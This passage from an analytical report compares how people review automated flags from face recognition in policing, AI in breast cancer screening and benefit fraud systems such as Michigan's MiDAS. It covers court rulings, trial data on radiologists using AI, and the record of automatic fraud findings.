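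In *J.L.*, the police knew whom the caller meant but not whether he had done anything wrong. After the petrol station robbery, they would know that somebody had committed a crime but not whether it was Mark. In both cases they have to check the part in doubt. Confirming that Mark lives at the address on file and looks like his photograph would add as little as confirming the plaid shirt did in *J.L.*

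The writer of the letter in *Gates* predicted what two people would do, and police could check by watching them. A face match is weaker in that it supplies a name and a likeness but no inside knowledge of the crime. It does have some advantages over a bare tip, since it cannot be motivated by a grudge against Mark and researchers can measure how often the software is wrong.

The Court in *J.L.* also contrasted the anonymous caller with a known informant, whose reputation police can assess and whom they can hold responsible for lying. Police could similarly assess the track record of face recognition software if they logged how many of its leads were correct, but few do.

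A lineup is weaker evidence after a face match than after an anonymous tip, because the software chose Mark for looking like the robber and the cashier may pick him for the same reason. If a caller had named him out of spite, the cashier's opinion would be largely independent of the tip, as it would be of a DNA match. Police should investigate a face match at least as thoroughly as a tip, and give less weight to a lineup that follows it.

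### Witness and software compared

| Feature | Eyewitness | Face search | Reason for different safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it works from | A memory of one event, perhaps brief and frightening | An image that police can keep | Police should interview a witness early, but can preserve the original image for later tests |
| Certainty | A feeling, which feedback can change | A similarity score on the algorithm's own scale | A witness should state confidence at once, while a score needs its scale and threshold to mean anything |
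| Repetition | Each lineup can alter the memory | The same software, image, settings and gallery normally give the same result | A second lineup contaminates the evidence, while a rerun only repeats it |
| Passing time | The memory fades | The image stays the same, but software and galleries change | Police must record the version and date of a search |
| Suggestion | An officer's words or manner can steer the choice | An operator can choose the image, edits and settings | A witness needs a blind administrator, while a search needs a log of the operator's choices |
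| Absent offender | May pick the closest person | Returns the closest faces if there is no threshold | A witness needs a warning, while software needs a threshold |
| Other details | May recall a voice, height or conversation | Compares only faces | Police can check a candidate against details that the software ignored |
| Demographic differences | People are usually worse with faces from other ethnic groups | Error rates depend on the algorithm and the group | General research helps with witnesses, but each algorithm needs its own test |
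| Dishonesty | May lie or have a grudge | Has no motive, though its maker has a commercial interest | A lawyer can question a witness, but software needs independent testing |

Blind review carries over well because a person looks at the faces in both cases.

Fillers could also be used in candidate lists, but the usual list has none. A good lineup contains one suspect, and if it has five fillers, a witness who guesses at random will pick a filler five times out of six. On a candidate list, every face belongs to someone police could investigate, so a reviewer's guess always produces a suspect. Adding faces of people who cannot be guilty, as Stewart and Kukucka suggest, would make the list more like a proper lineup. A reviewer who sees only the top candidate is like a witness at a showup, where police present a single person.

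Police should also record the first result from both witnesses and face searches. With a witness, this captures the memory before anybody can influence it. The reason is different for a face search, where an operator who dislikes the first result can crop the picture, brighten it or try another database. If each new version of the image has an independent 10% chance of returning a convincing innocent lookalike, an operator who tries five versions has a 41% chance of finding at least one. The log should therefore keep the failed searches as well as the successful one.

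A similarity score of 0.90 measures only how alike two faces are. It can look like a witness's statement that she is 90% sure, but the witness is giving her opinion on whether this is the man she saw.

A few records are necessary only for software:

- The version matters because a vendor can replace the algorithm, and an error rate for the old one may not apply to the new one.
- The threshold and gallery size determine how many innocent people a search is likely to return. Michael King, a biometrics expert, told New Jersey's Supreme Court that police may set a low threshold to make sure the list is full.
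- Edits can change which faces score highest, so another examiner needs the picture before and after them.
- The full candidate list shows who else resembled the offender and where the suspect ranked.
- Error rates by demographic group can differ enormously from the average, as the National Physical Laboratory found for Black women.

Most of these safeguards have no equivalent for a human witness. For example, nobody can list everyone a witness has ever seen and rank them by how much they look like the robber, though such a list might help the defence.

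### When software may deserve more trust

One large advantage of software over a witness is that researchers can test it thousands of times under the same conditions. Experiments show how witnesses perform on average, but they can't show how accurate the petrol station cashier is, and her memory of this robbery can be cleanly tested only once.

Police can keep the probe image and run it through another algorithm later. An expert can blur sharp pictures until they resemble the probe image and measure how often the software then fails. If a witness had a poor view, nobody can recover it and test it in this way.

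These advantages could justify trusting software more than a witness for some tasks. For example, police may want to know whether someone they have arrested is the person in an earlier custody photograph. They can take a sharp picture and compare the two without searching millions of faces, and they can use fingerprints to settle any doubt. A well-tested algorithm will probably compare the pictures better than an officer who has never met the person, since the best algorithm in the test by Phillips and colleagues did far better than untrained people on hard pairs of faces.

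The argument is much weaker for a blurred still and a national gallery. A laboratory's error rate applies only if the software version, image quality, threshold, gallery and mix of people are close enough to those in the case. In a brief to New Jersey's Supreme Court, the privacy group EPIC (2025) argues that each search presents its own risk of error. Error rates are still useful, since a doctor also relies on average results when testing one patient, but someone has to show that the laboratory conditions were close enough to those of the search.

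Witnesses who know the suspect have an advantage that software lacks. People recognise a friend or relative far more reliably than a stranger, even in a poor picture, and the experiments on lineups concern strangers. The court in *Turnbull* warned that people still make mistakes when recognising someone they know. If an employer recognises Mark on the footage before hearing about any face search, that recognition would usually be better evidence than the search.

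### How lawyers challenge a witness or a machine

A defence lawyer can ask the cashier where she stood, how dark it was, what she first told police and whether an officer said anything about her choice. Cross-examination works less well on an honest mistake than on a lie, because a mistaken witness believes what she says. A record of the first lineup is therefore very useful, since the lawyer can use it to show that she hesitated or first picked somebody else, without having to make her look dishonest.

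Software cannot be cross-examined. In *Machine Testimony* (2017), Andrea Roth, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that when a machine's output contains a claim about the world, its credibility needs testing much as a witness's does. A witness may be wrong because he lied, misremembered, saw badly or expressed himself unclearly, while a machine's output may be wrong because of its design, an operator's input error, a worn part or an ambiguous result. Cross-examining the operator reveals little about the machine's design.

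Roth discusses several possible substitutes for cross-examination, including disclosure before trial, access for the other side to test the machine with different inputs, the use of earlier outputs that contradict the one in court, and evidence from the people who designed or operated the machine. She also considers requiring corroboration for some machine claims. Outputs can contradict each other, as they did in a 2016 New York murder case when two programs, TrueAllele and STRmix, reached different conclusions about the same DNA sample.

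A defence expert could repeat a face search with the unedited image, then remove the defendant's photographs from the gallery and see whether someone else scores almost as highly. If an unrelated man scores 0.84 and the defendant scored 0.85, a jury should know that. The expert can do this only if the police kept the image, the settings and the results, and the defence gets access.

### Disclosure in New Jersey

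New Jersey's courts have examined these details more closely than most. In 2019 somebody robbed a phone shop in Hudson County at gunpoint, and police sent security footage for a face search, which returned Francisco Arteaga. According to Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops’ use* (2024), he said he had never been to New Jersey, and police had little other evidence. In *State v. Arteaga*, Judge Mawla (2023) wrote for an appeal court that prosecutors had to give Arteaga thirteen items about the search. Route Fifty reports that the prosecutors said they could not supply them, and that Arteaga spent nearly four years in custody.

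Three years later, New Jersey's Supreme Court narrowed the ruling in *State v. Tybear Miles*. Justice Fasciale (2026) wrote for a unanimous court that the thirteen items are not a checklist for every case.

Miles's case began with a fatal shooting in Jersey City in June 2021. A confidential informant who had not seen the shooting watched footage recorded two blocks away and recognised a man he knew as "Fat Daddy". He gave police the man's Instagram account, and they ran a face search with its profile picture. An officer reported "a positive match" for Miles. Police then showed the informant a photograph of Miles, apparently by itself, and he confirmed that this was Fat Daddy. Miles's sister and ex-girlfriend later recognised him in stills taken about 90 minutes before the shooting, but nobody identified him as the gunman.

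The prosecution eventually handed over four pages of results from what seem to be two searches. One ranked Miles eighth out of ten candidates. The other listed five different pictures of him as the top five matches. The second result is much more impressive, but a jury could not judge either without knowing which images and settings the police had used. The New Jersey State Police had no record of the request, so the origin of the results was also unclear.

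The prosecution argued that face recognition was only an investigative tool and that it would not use the match at trial. The court still ordered disclosure, because Miles's lawyers could use the information to challenge the witnesses, criticise the investigation, or show that another man on the candidate list might be the offender. The state's attorney general had already conceded that police should disclose basic facts about how they used the software.

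| Subject | *Arteaga*, 2023 | *Miles*, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Name, version, error rates, NIST results, features measured and source code | Name, maker, version and performance figures; proprietary details only if the defence shows a particular need |
| Images | Original probe and every edited copy | The same |
| Results | Matched photograph, score, scale, and the full candidate list or its first 20 entries | Matched photographs and information about the scores |
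| Gallery | Size, sources, retention and access | Information about the database |
| Operator | Report, notes, name and training | The same |

Fasciale wrote that this basic information will be the minimum for a fair trial in most cases. Miles can still ask for the source code later, but his lawyer told the court he did not know whether it would help. Source code is probably less useful than access to the working software, because a neural network's behaviour depends mostly on numbers it learned in training. Reading the code would not show how often the network confuses two men in a blurred picture.

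The compromise is sensible because it makes disclosure of the most useful records routine and leaves the dispute over trade secrets to cases where those secrets matter. But it came five years after the shooting, and disclosure after an indictment comes too late to prevent a wrongful arrest. Detroit's requirement to attach the lead report to a warrant request gives a judge some of the same information before anyone is in custody, though neither rule helps if the police kept no record.

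### Proposed Rule 707

US federal courts have no specific rule for an AI result that a party presents without an expert. Rule 702 requires an expert to use sufficient facts and reliable methods, and to apply those methods reliably. A party might avoid these requirements by calling someone who operated the software but cannot explain it. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Judge Furman (2026) gives the example of face recognition presented by a witness who merely "pressed the button".

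Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same requirements to the AI result itself. According to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee that drafts federal evidence rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. Some commentators said the problem was already arising in criminal cases, while others wanted to wait. The American Association for Justice, a group of trial lawyers, feared that the wording would cover ordinary location data and security footage. Others worried about the cost of experts for poorer litigants.

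Roth supported regulating such evidence but proposed the narrower phrase "computer-generated conclusions". Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that when critics said the rule would let in AI evidence without an expert, she replied that "the status quo already allows this".

In May 2026 the committee revised the draft instead of sending it forward. The new version covers artificial intelligence, requires notice to the other side and normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, though a judge could accept other proof of reliability in exceptional circumstances. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that panellists at a meeting on 15 October still struggled to separate AI from ordinary software. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than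 three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI evidence project.

Even if the rule takes effect, it will apply to few face searches, because it covers only AI evidence that a party presents at trial. Police mostly use a match to find a suspect, and prosecutors then rely on the witness who picked him from a lineup. The jury may hear the witness's identification without any evidence from the software that flagged the suspect.

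## How are AI flags reviewed in medical screening?

Breast screening programmes had a routine for checking doubtful findings before they adopted AI. A second person reads the scan, colleagues settle disagreements, and a different kind of test follows before any cancer treatment begins. Researchers have now measured the effects of adding AI to this routine, in studies far larger than any of the face-matching experiments.

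### From mammogram to biopsy

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. In most organised European screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. In Germany they read it independently. If either finds it suspicious, both discuss it with a head radiologist in a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the clinic recalls the woman for further tests, such as ultrasound or magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Some women then have a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a little tissue for a pathologist to examine.

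British programmes call the discussion arbitration, and their rules for it vary. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, studied one London centre that arbitrated only when two readers disagreed and another that also arbitrated when both wanted to recall the woman.

Each step removes many false alarms. The table uses figures for 461,818 German women from *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025).

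| Stage | Women per 1,000 screened |
| --- | --- |
| Consensus conference | 118 |
| Recall for further tests | 42 |
| Biopsy | 10 |
| Cancer diagnosis | 6 |

About 85% of the recalled women did not have cancer, but further imaging spared most of them a biopsy.

### Where AI enters

AI can do several jobs in this routine, and each leaves a different task to people.

| AI's job | What people still do | Error that can remain |
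| --- | --- | --- |
| Sort scans by risk | One radiologist reads most scans, two read the riskiest | The only reader misses a cancer that the software scored low |
| Mark suspicious regions | The radiologist judges each mark | The radiologist accepts a false mark or neglects an unmarked area |
| Replace one of two readers | One person reads, and others arbitrate disagreements | The arbitrators overrule a correct flag |
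| Prompt a second look at a scan read as normal | The radiologist keeps or changes the decision | The radiologist rejects a correct prompt |
| Clear low-risk scans | Nobody reads them | Nobody sees a cancer that the software missed |

### The Swedish trial

The strongest evidence comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

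The software, Transpara, scored each scan from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each scan that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and nearly all the rest had a single reader. The radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to read the scan before turning on the software's marks. They were also told to recall every woman in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

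*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) later added figures on interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen.

| Result | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
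| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
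| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and they recalled only seven more women who turned out not to have cancer. The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did, but it did not establish a reduction. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless reports a reduction as a finding. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that Gommers and her co-authors acknowledged the study was "not powered to show superiority".

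The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women whose scans the software placed in its highest category, although their instructions were to recall all but the obvious false positives. They therefore rejected about 400 of the software's strongest flags, which shows that they exercised judgement. Researchers would have to follow what happened to those women to find out whether each rejection was correct.

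The trial also can't separate the software's contribution from the radiologists'. It compared two complete screening routines, which differed in the number of readers, the information they saw and the instructions for recall. Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the risk scores deliberately, to create a "beneficial bias". High scores were meant to make radiologists look harder, and low scores to reduce needless recalls. This makes use of automation bias, which helps as long as the score is right. No group of radiologists saw only the marks or only the scores, so nobody can say which led to the detection of the 76 extra cancers.

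An earlier analysis of the trial's first 80,000 women found a 20% gain in detection, compared with 29% for the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the software and perhaps trusted it more as recalled women's results came back. False recalls did not rise noticeably, so any extra trust did no visible harm. But the trial used one AI product, one make of mammography machine and 16 mostly experienced radiologists. A radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) warns that the results may not hold elsewhere.

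### The German study

The German study, PRAIM, ran at 12 screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Its software, Vara, labelled the least suspicious 57% of scans "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. It also flagged the most suspicious 1.5%, but did not show the flag to the radiologist at first. If the radiologist read one of these scans as normal, an alert appeared with the suspicious region marked, and the radiologist had to either keep or change the decision. Eisemann and colleagues call this a safety net.

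| What happened to scans the software rated highly suspicious | Number |
| --- | --- |
| All such scans in the AI group | 3,959 |
| A radiologist read the scan as normal and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| The radiologist changed the decision | 1,077 |
| The clinic recalled the woman | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

Radiologists accepted about half of the alerts, and only half of those led to a recall. Of the women recalled this way, 38% (204) had cancer, compared with about 15% of all women recalled in the AI group, so the software and human review together selected women well. Eisemann and colleagues say that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, but a second radiologist also read each scan and might have noticed some of them. It is also unclear how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct. The researchers plan to investigate this after two to three years of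 follow-up.

Unlike MASAI, PRAIM did not assign scans at random. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each scan, and they could see the "normal" label before choosing. Some used the AI viewer to read the scans labelled normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the usual software could enlarge all four images at once. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis to give the most weight to scans that had a similar chance of ending up in the AI group or the comparison group, given which radiologists read them and whether the software had labelled them normal.

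| Result | AI group, unadjusted | Control group, unadjusted | AI group, adjusted | Control group, adjusted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

The gain in detection appears with or without the adjustment, and the randomised MASAI trial found a similar gain. The claim that AI did not increase recalls depends on the adjustment, which reversed the direction of the difference in recall rates. The researchers got similar results with several other methods, but no adjustment is as convincing as random assignment. Some of the researchers work for Vara, the company that makes the software.

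The "normal" label may have affected how carefully radiologists read the scans. Those in the AI group spent a median of 16 seconds on scans with the label and 30 seconds on scans with neither a label nor an alert. Among scans labelled normal, they found 20 cancers in 154,891, while the control group found 25 in 107,164, almost twice the rate. Less careful reading could explain the difference, but it doesn't fit with the AI group recalling slightly more of the women with these scans. With so few cancers, chance or the way radiologists chose their scans could also account for the difference.

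### When AI replaces the second reader

Warren and colleagues tested what happens when people arbitrate between a human reader and a machine. They replaced the second reader with Google's software on old scans from about 45,600 women. Pairs of current readers then arbitrated 8,732 cases. The researchers followed the women's records for 39 months, so they could also count interval cancers and cancers found at the next screening round.

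The table shows the results if either reader's flag had been enough for a recall, and then the results after arbitration.

| Share | Person and AI, before | Person and AI, after | Two people, before | Two people, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women without cancer who were correctly cleared | 88.2% | 96.8% | 91.3% | 96.5% |
| Screen-detected cancers flagged | 99.1% | 92.3% | 100% | 92.6% |
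| Interval cancers flagged | 32.4% | 8.8% | 15.4% | 5.9% |
| Next-round cancers flagged | 34.0% | 8.1% | 12.8% | 5.5% |

Arbitration made the software usable, since otherwise the clinics would have recalled nearly 12% of women without cancer. But it also removed most of the software's advantage in finding cancers early. In the AI group, arbitration prevented about 3,900 false recalls and about 120 correct ones, or one correct recall for every 33 false ones.

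The arbitrators overruled the software in 93 cases where the woman turned out to have cancer. Experts had recorded where the cancer was in 84 of them. In 36 of the 84, the software had marked the wrong place, so the arbitrators had good reason to reject the mark. In 24, it had marked only the right place, and these are the clearest missed opportunities. Warren and colleagues think software that explained its flags better might help arbitrators recognise such cases.

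Arbitration also takes up some of the time that AI saves. The number of arbitrations rose by 53% overall, and by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements. The researchers estimate that total reading time still fell by 40%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading.

The British GEMINI study's design makes AI's contribution easier to see. According to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the usual readers and the arbitrator decided whether to recall someone without seeing the AI result. If they decided against a recall but the software had flagged the scan, two or three senior readers looked again with the suspicious region marked. Any cancer found at this extra step was therefore one that the usual process had missed. However, a second look by senior readers might find some cancers without AI.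 A study could measure this by also sending them a random selection of unflagged scans.

### What happens when the software is wrong?

The best-known experiment on automation bias in breast screening is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

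| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A more recent experiment suggests that experience protects readers from false AI flags better than this. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the software falsely flagged an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings both times. But each percentage comes from only 30 readings, and looking for an aneurysm is a different task from rating a mammogram.

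A person reading a scan can also classify it correctly but recommend the wrong care. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists assessed breast images alongside incorrect risk estimates. In 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, they changed the patient's care to follow the estimate. A clinic that checks only how its staff classify scans would miss these errors, so it should also check what they recommend.

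Wrong AI results can still mislead people who make their own decision first, as the face-matching experiments also found. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, participants interpreted X-rays before seeing the software's answer. Their accuracy then rose by 13.4 percentage points when the answer was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, or by 9.6 points among students. These losses are much smaller than those in the Dratsch experiment, but the two studies differed in too many ways to show that deciding first was the reason. In MASAI and PRAIM, radiologists saw the AI's marks only after reading the scan, and neither study tested showing the marks earlier.

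AI can also make people more confident without good reason. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainees why they had revised their assessments after seeing AI results. When only their confidence had changed, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the software more than their own first judgement. If a colleague is certain, an arbitrator should therefore ask whether they were certain before they saw the AI result.

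Radiologists who rely on AI for years might also lose skill, including the ability to notice the software's mistakes. MASAI could not test this because its radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read, so they kept practising without AI. A programme that uses AI on every scan would end that practice and might also give each radiologist fewer scans. With 44% fewer readings and the same number of radiologists, someone who used to read 5,000 scans a year would read about 2,800. A programme could protect and measure skill by having each radiologist read some scans without AI every month and comparing the results over time.

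### Cancers in scans that the software did not flag

Reviewing flagged scans can catch false alarms but not cancers the software scored too low to flag, because the reviewer never sees those scans. A Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, found that the newer version of one product gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected but only 44.5% of interval cancers, about the same share of interval cancers as the older version did.

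People would have missed many of those interval cancers too. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists looked back at the screening images of 46 women who later had interval cancers. In 41% of cases, they could see no sign of cancer. The software marked the right place in 35% of the 46 cases and the wrong place in 24%.

The number of missed cancers can also change after a programme adopts the software. When researchers ran Google's system at 12 British sites, they had to adjust its threshold because the new scans differed from earlier ones, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. A programme that reviews only flagged scans might not notice such a shift for years.

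The safest remedy is for a person to read every scan, as in MASAI and PRAIM, but this takes time and most scans are normal. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans the software labelled normal, the programme would have missed 20 of the 1,679 cancers found in the AI group, or 1.2%, and its recall rate would have been 15% lower than the control group's. The calculation includes only cancers that the radiologists found, so it leaves out any that both they and the software missed.

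A Spanish trial of 31,301 women tested letting software clear low-risk scans by itself. This reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%, according to the abstract reproduced by France's Institut National du Cancer. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. Recalls also rose by nearly 15%, according to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Two radiologists also read every scan in the usual way, so they could catch cancers that the software had cleared, but a programme that adopted the approach to save time would lose this protection.

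A screening programme could check for missed cancers by having people read a random sample of the scans that AI cleared, but the sample would have to be very large. In PRAIM, radiologists found 45 cancers among 262,055 scans labelled normal, or one in about 5,800. A 1% sample would contain about 2,600 scans and have only a 36% chance of including any of those cancers. The programme would learn more from each reading if it sampled mostly scans that scored just below the cut-off, where missed cancers are probably more common.

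Two other checks don't depend on finding rare cancers by chance. After each software update, a programme can run a set of scans with known cancers through the software to see whether it still flags them. This would have been useful in PRAIM, whose AI models changed three times during the study. The programme can also match its records to a cancer registry to find women diagnosed after a clear scan. The registry includes cancers that no reader would have spotted, but the results take about two years.

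### Why medicine can tolerate more false flags

About 70% of the women recalled in the AI group of the MASAI trial did not have cancer. A face-matching system would not be considered a success if 70% of the people arrested after a match were innocent. But a recall does far less harm than an arrest, and the tests that follow are much better at revealing a mistake.

An ultrasound or MRI scan measures different physical properties from an X-ray, and a biopsy shows the cells. Normal tissue that looks like a tumour on a mammogram will usually look normal under a microscope. These follow-up tests therefore provide independent corroboration, unlike a lineup after a face search.

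A woman flagged in breast screening and her clinic both want to know whether she has cancer, so she has good reason to mention a family history or an earlier benign lump. In a police investigation, a suspect may say nothing on a lawyer's advice, and the detective may be under pressure to close the case.

Clinics usually find out whether their screening decisions were correct. The MASAI researchers checked pathology reports, patient records and a regional cancer registry, which let them count both false recalls and missed cancers. Police forces rarely have such complete information, since a dropped charge doesn't establish who committed the crime.

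Unlike someone facing arrest, a woman can refuse screening, a recall or a biopsy, but her consent to the use of AI may be less explicit. Invitations in MASAI described the trial and let women opt out, which 172 of 106,106 did. The Swedish ethics authority did not require written consent. In PRAIM, the clinics told women about the software, and the ethics committee waived informed consent. In GEMINI, a clinician told women who came back after a recall prompted by AI that the software had found the suspicious region.

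### Anxiety, biopsies and overdiagnosis

A false recall can cause days or weeks of fear, and some women have a needle biopsy that finds no cancer. In PRAIM, this was the result of about 40% of biopsies, or roughly 1,950 women across both groups. AI can reduce some of these harms. In Denmark's programme, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63% of screens with AI-assisted reading, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

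Overdiagnosis is harder to detect. It means finding a cancer that would never have harmed the woman, who may then have surgery or radiotherapy she did not need. A biopsy cannot detect it, because the cells are cancerous. The concern is greatest for in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so.

In PRAIM, after adjustment, radiologists using AI found 1.4 in situ cancers of the milk ducts per 1,000 women, compared with 0.8 without it. For invasive cancers, the rates were 5.2 and 4.8, a difference that could be due to chance. More than half of the gain in detection therefore came from in situ cancers. MASAI's results are more encouraging, since 53 of the 76 extra cancers found with AI were invasive, and reading with AI found no more low-grade in situ cancers of the ducts than standard reading did. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*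 interprets this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis.

Screening found 76 more cancers in MASAI's AI group, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers in the following two years. Chance may explain part of the gap. The other extra cancers would have appeared after those two years or not at all, and it is not yet clear which was more common. If AI mostly found cancers earlier, the AI group should have fewer cancers in later screening rounds. Finding mostly harmless cancers would lead to little or no drop.

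### Can software read scans without a person?

A binding national guideline requires two radiologists to read each scan in Germany's screening programme. Eisemann and colleagues want guidelines to define when AI could replace double reading, after an assessment of the risks and legal consequences. Gommers and colleagues conclude that programmes may consider AI-supported screening for routine use, but in their trial at least one radiologist read every scan. Several programmes in Sweden and Denmark already use AI, largely because they lack staff, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*.

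In British breast screening, two people still read each mammogram. Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* that a trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites is testing whether software can replace the second reader. The pressure to change is strong because the UK is short of radiologists. Warren and colleagues put the shortage at 30% and expect it to reach 40% by 2028.

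Some evidence supports replacing both of the radiologists who read each mammogram with AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 93% to 104%). *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* modelled screening by AI alone and found that it would miss fewer cancers than double reading (85 compared with 144) but produce substantially more false positives (4,097).

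Human review is easier to justify for flagged scans than for those with the lowest scores. Without arbitration, the London clinics would have recalled thousands more women who did not have cancer. In PRAIM, human readers found very few cancers among the scans the software had labelled normal. A programme could reasonably consider letting software clear those scans if it tracked later cancers and had people read a sample large enough to reveal a change.

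## How are automated fraud flags reviewed?

To review a fraud flag, a benefits office has to work out from wage records, bank statements and the claimant's own account whether a payment was wrong and, if so, why. It has no test equivalent to the biopsy that usually settles whether a patient with a suspicious mammogram has cancer. In several large scandals, agencies stopped payments or demanded money before checking this evidence.

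### What a fraud flag can establish

A fraud flag can come from a mismatch between two records, such as a benefit claim and a tax return, or from a rule that officials wrote, such as one that flags anyone who fails to return a form. It can also come from a risk score, which software calculates by finding patterns in past cases and rating how closely a new claim resembles those that staff judged to be wrong.

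With most fraud flags, the agency already knows who the claimant is and has to find out whether anything wrong occurred, whereas a face search starts with a crime and suggests who committed it. A mismatch between wages and a claim is evidence of an overpayment, but it is very weak evidence of intentional fraud, because the claimant may have misunderstood a form or the agency may have made the mistake.

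Only two of the five systems below used machine learning.

| System | What raised the flag | Machine learning | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiDAS, Michigan, 2013–15 | Mismatched records and programmed rules | No | Software made most of the fraud findings by itself |
| Robodebt, Australia, 2015–19 | Yearly income compared with benefit claims | No | Officials treated an average as proof of debt |
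| Dutch childcare benefits, from 2013 | Risk score | Yes | Reviewers did not know why a claim had scored highly |
| UK child benefit, 2025 | Travel records | No | Staff suspended payments before checking for a UK job |
| Smart Check, Amsterdam, 2023 | Risk score | Yes | The score chose cases no better than caseworkers had |

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the software searched for discrepancies in claimants' records, sent them questionnaires, decided whether they had committed fraud and began collecting money from them, including from their wages and tax refunds. It used logic trees, or branching sets of programmed rules. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit, a federal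 appeals court, explained that certain multiple-choice answers led to a fraud finding, as did failing to answer.

MiDAS checked claims going back six years, so some of its questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using. Anyone who did not reply within ten days was found to have committed deliberate fraud, the U.S. District Court wrote. Honest and guilty people alike would miss a questionnaire sent to an account they no longer checked, so the lack of a reply was almost no evidence of fraud.

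The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, then reviewed every case from the MiDAS period that the claimant had not appealed. The table shows the final results from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Who made the original finding | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
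| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| An investigator, after a referral from the software | 22,589 | 44% |

The figure of 93% that is also cited comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported.

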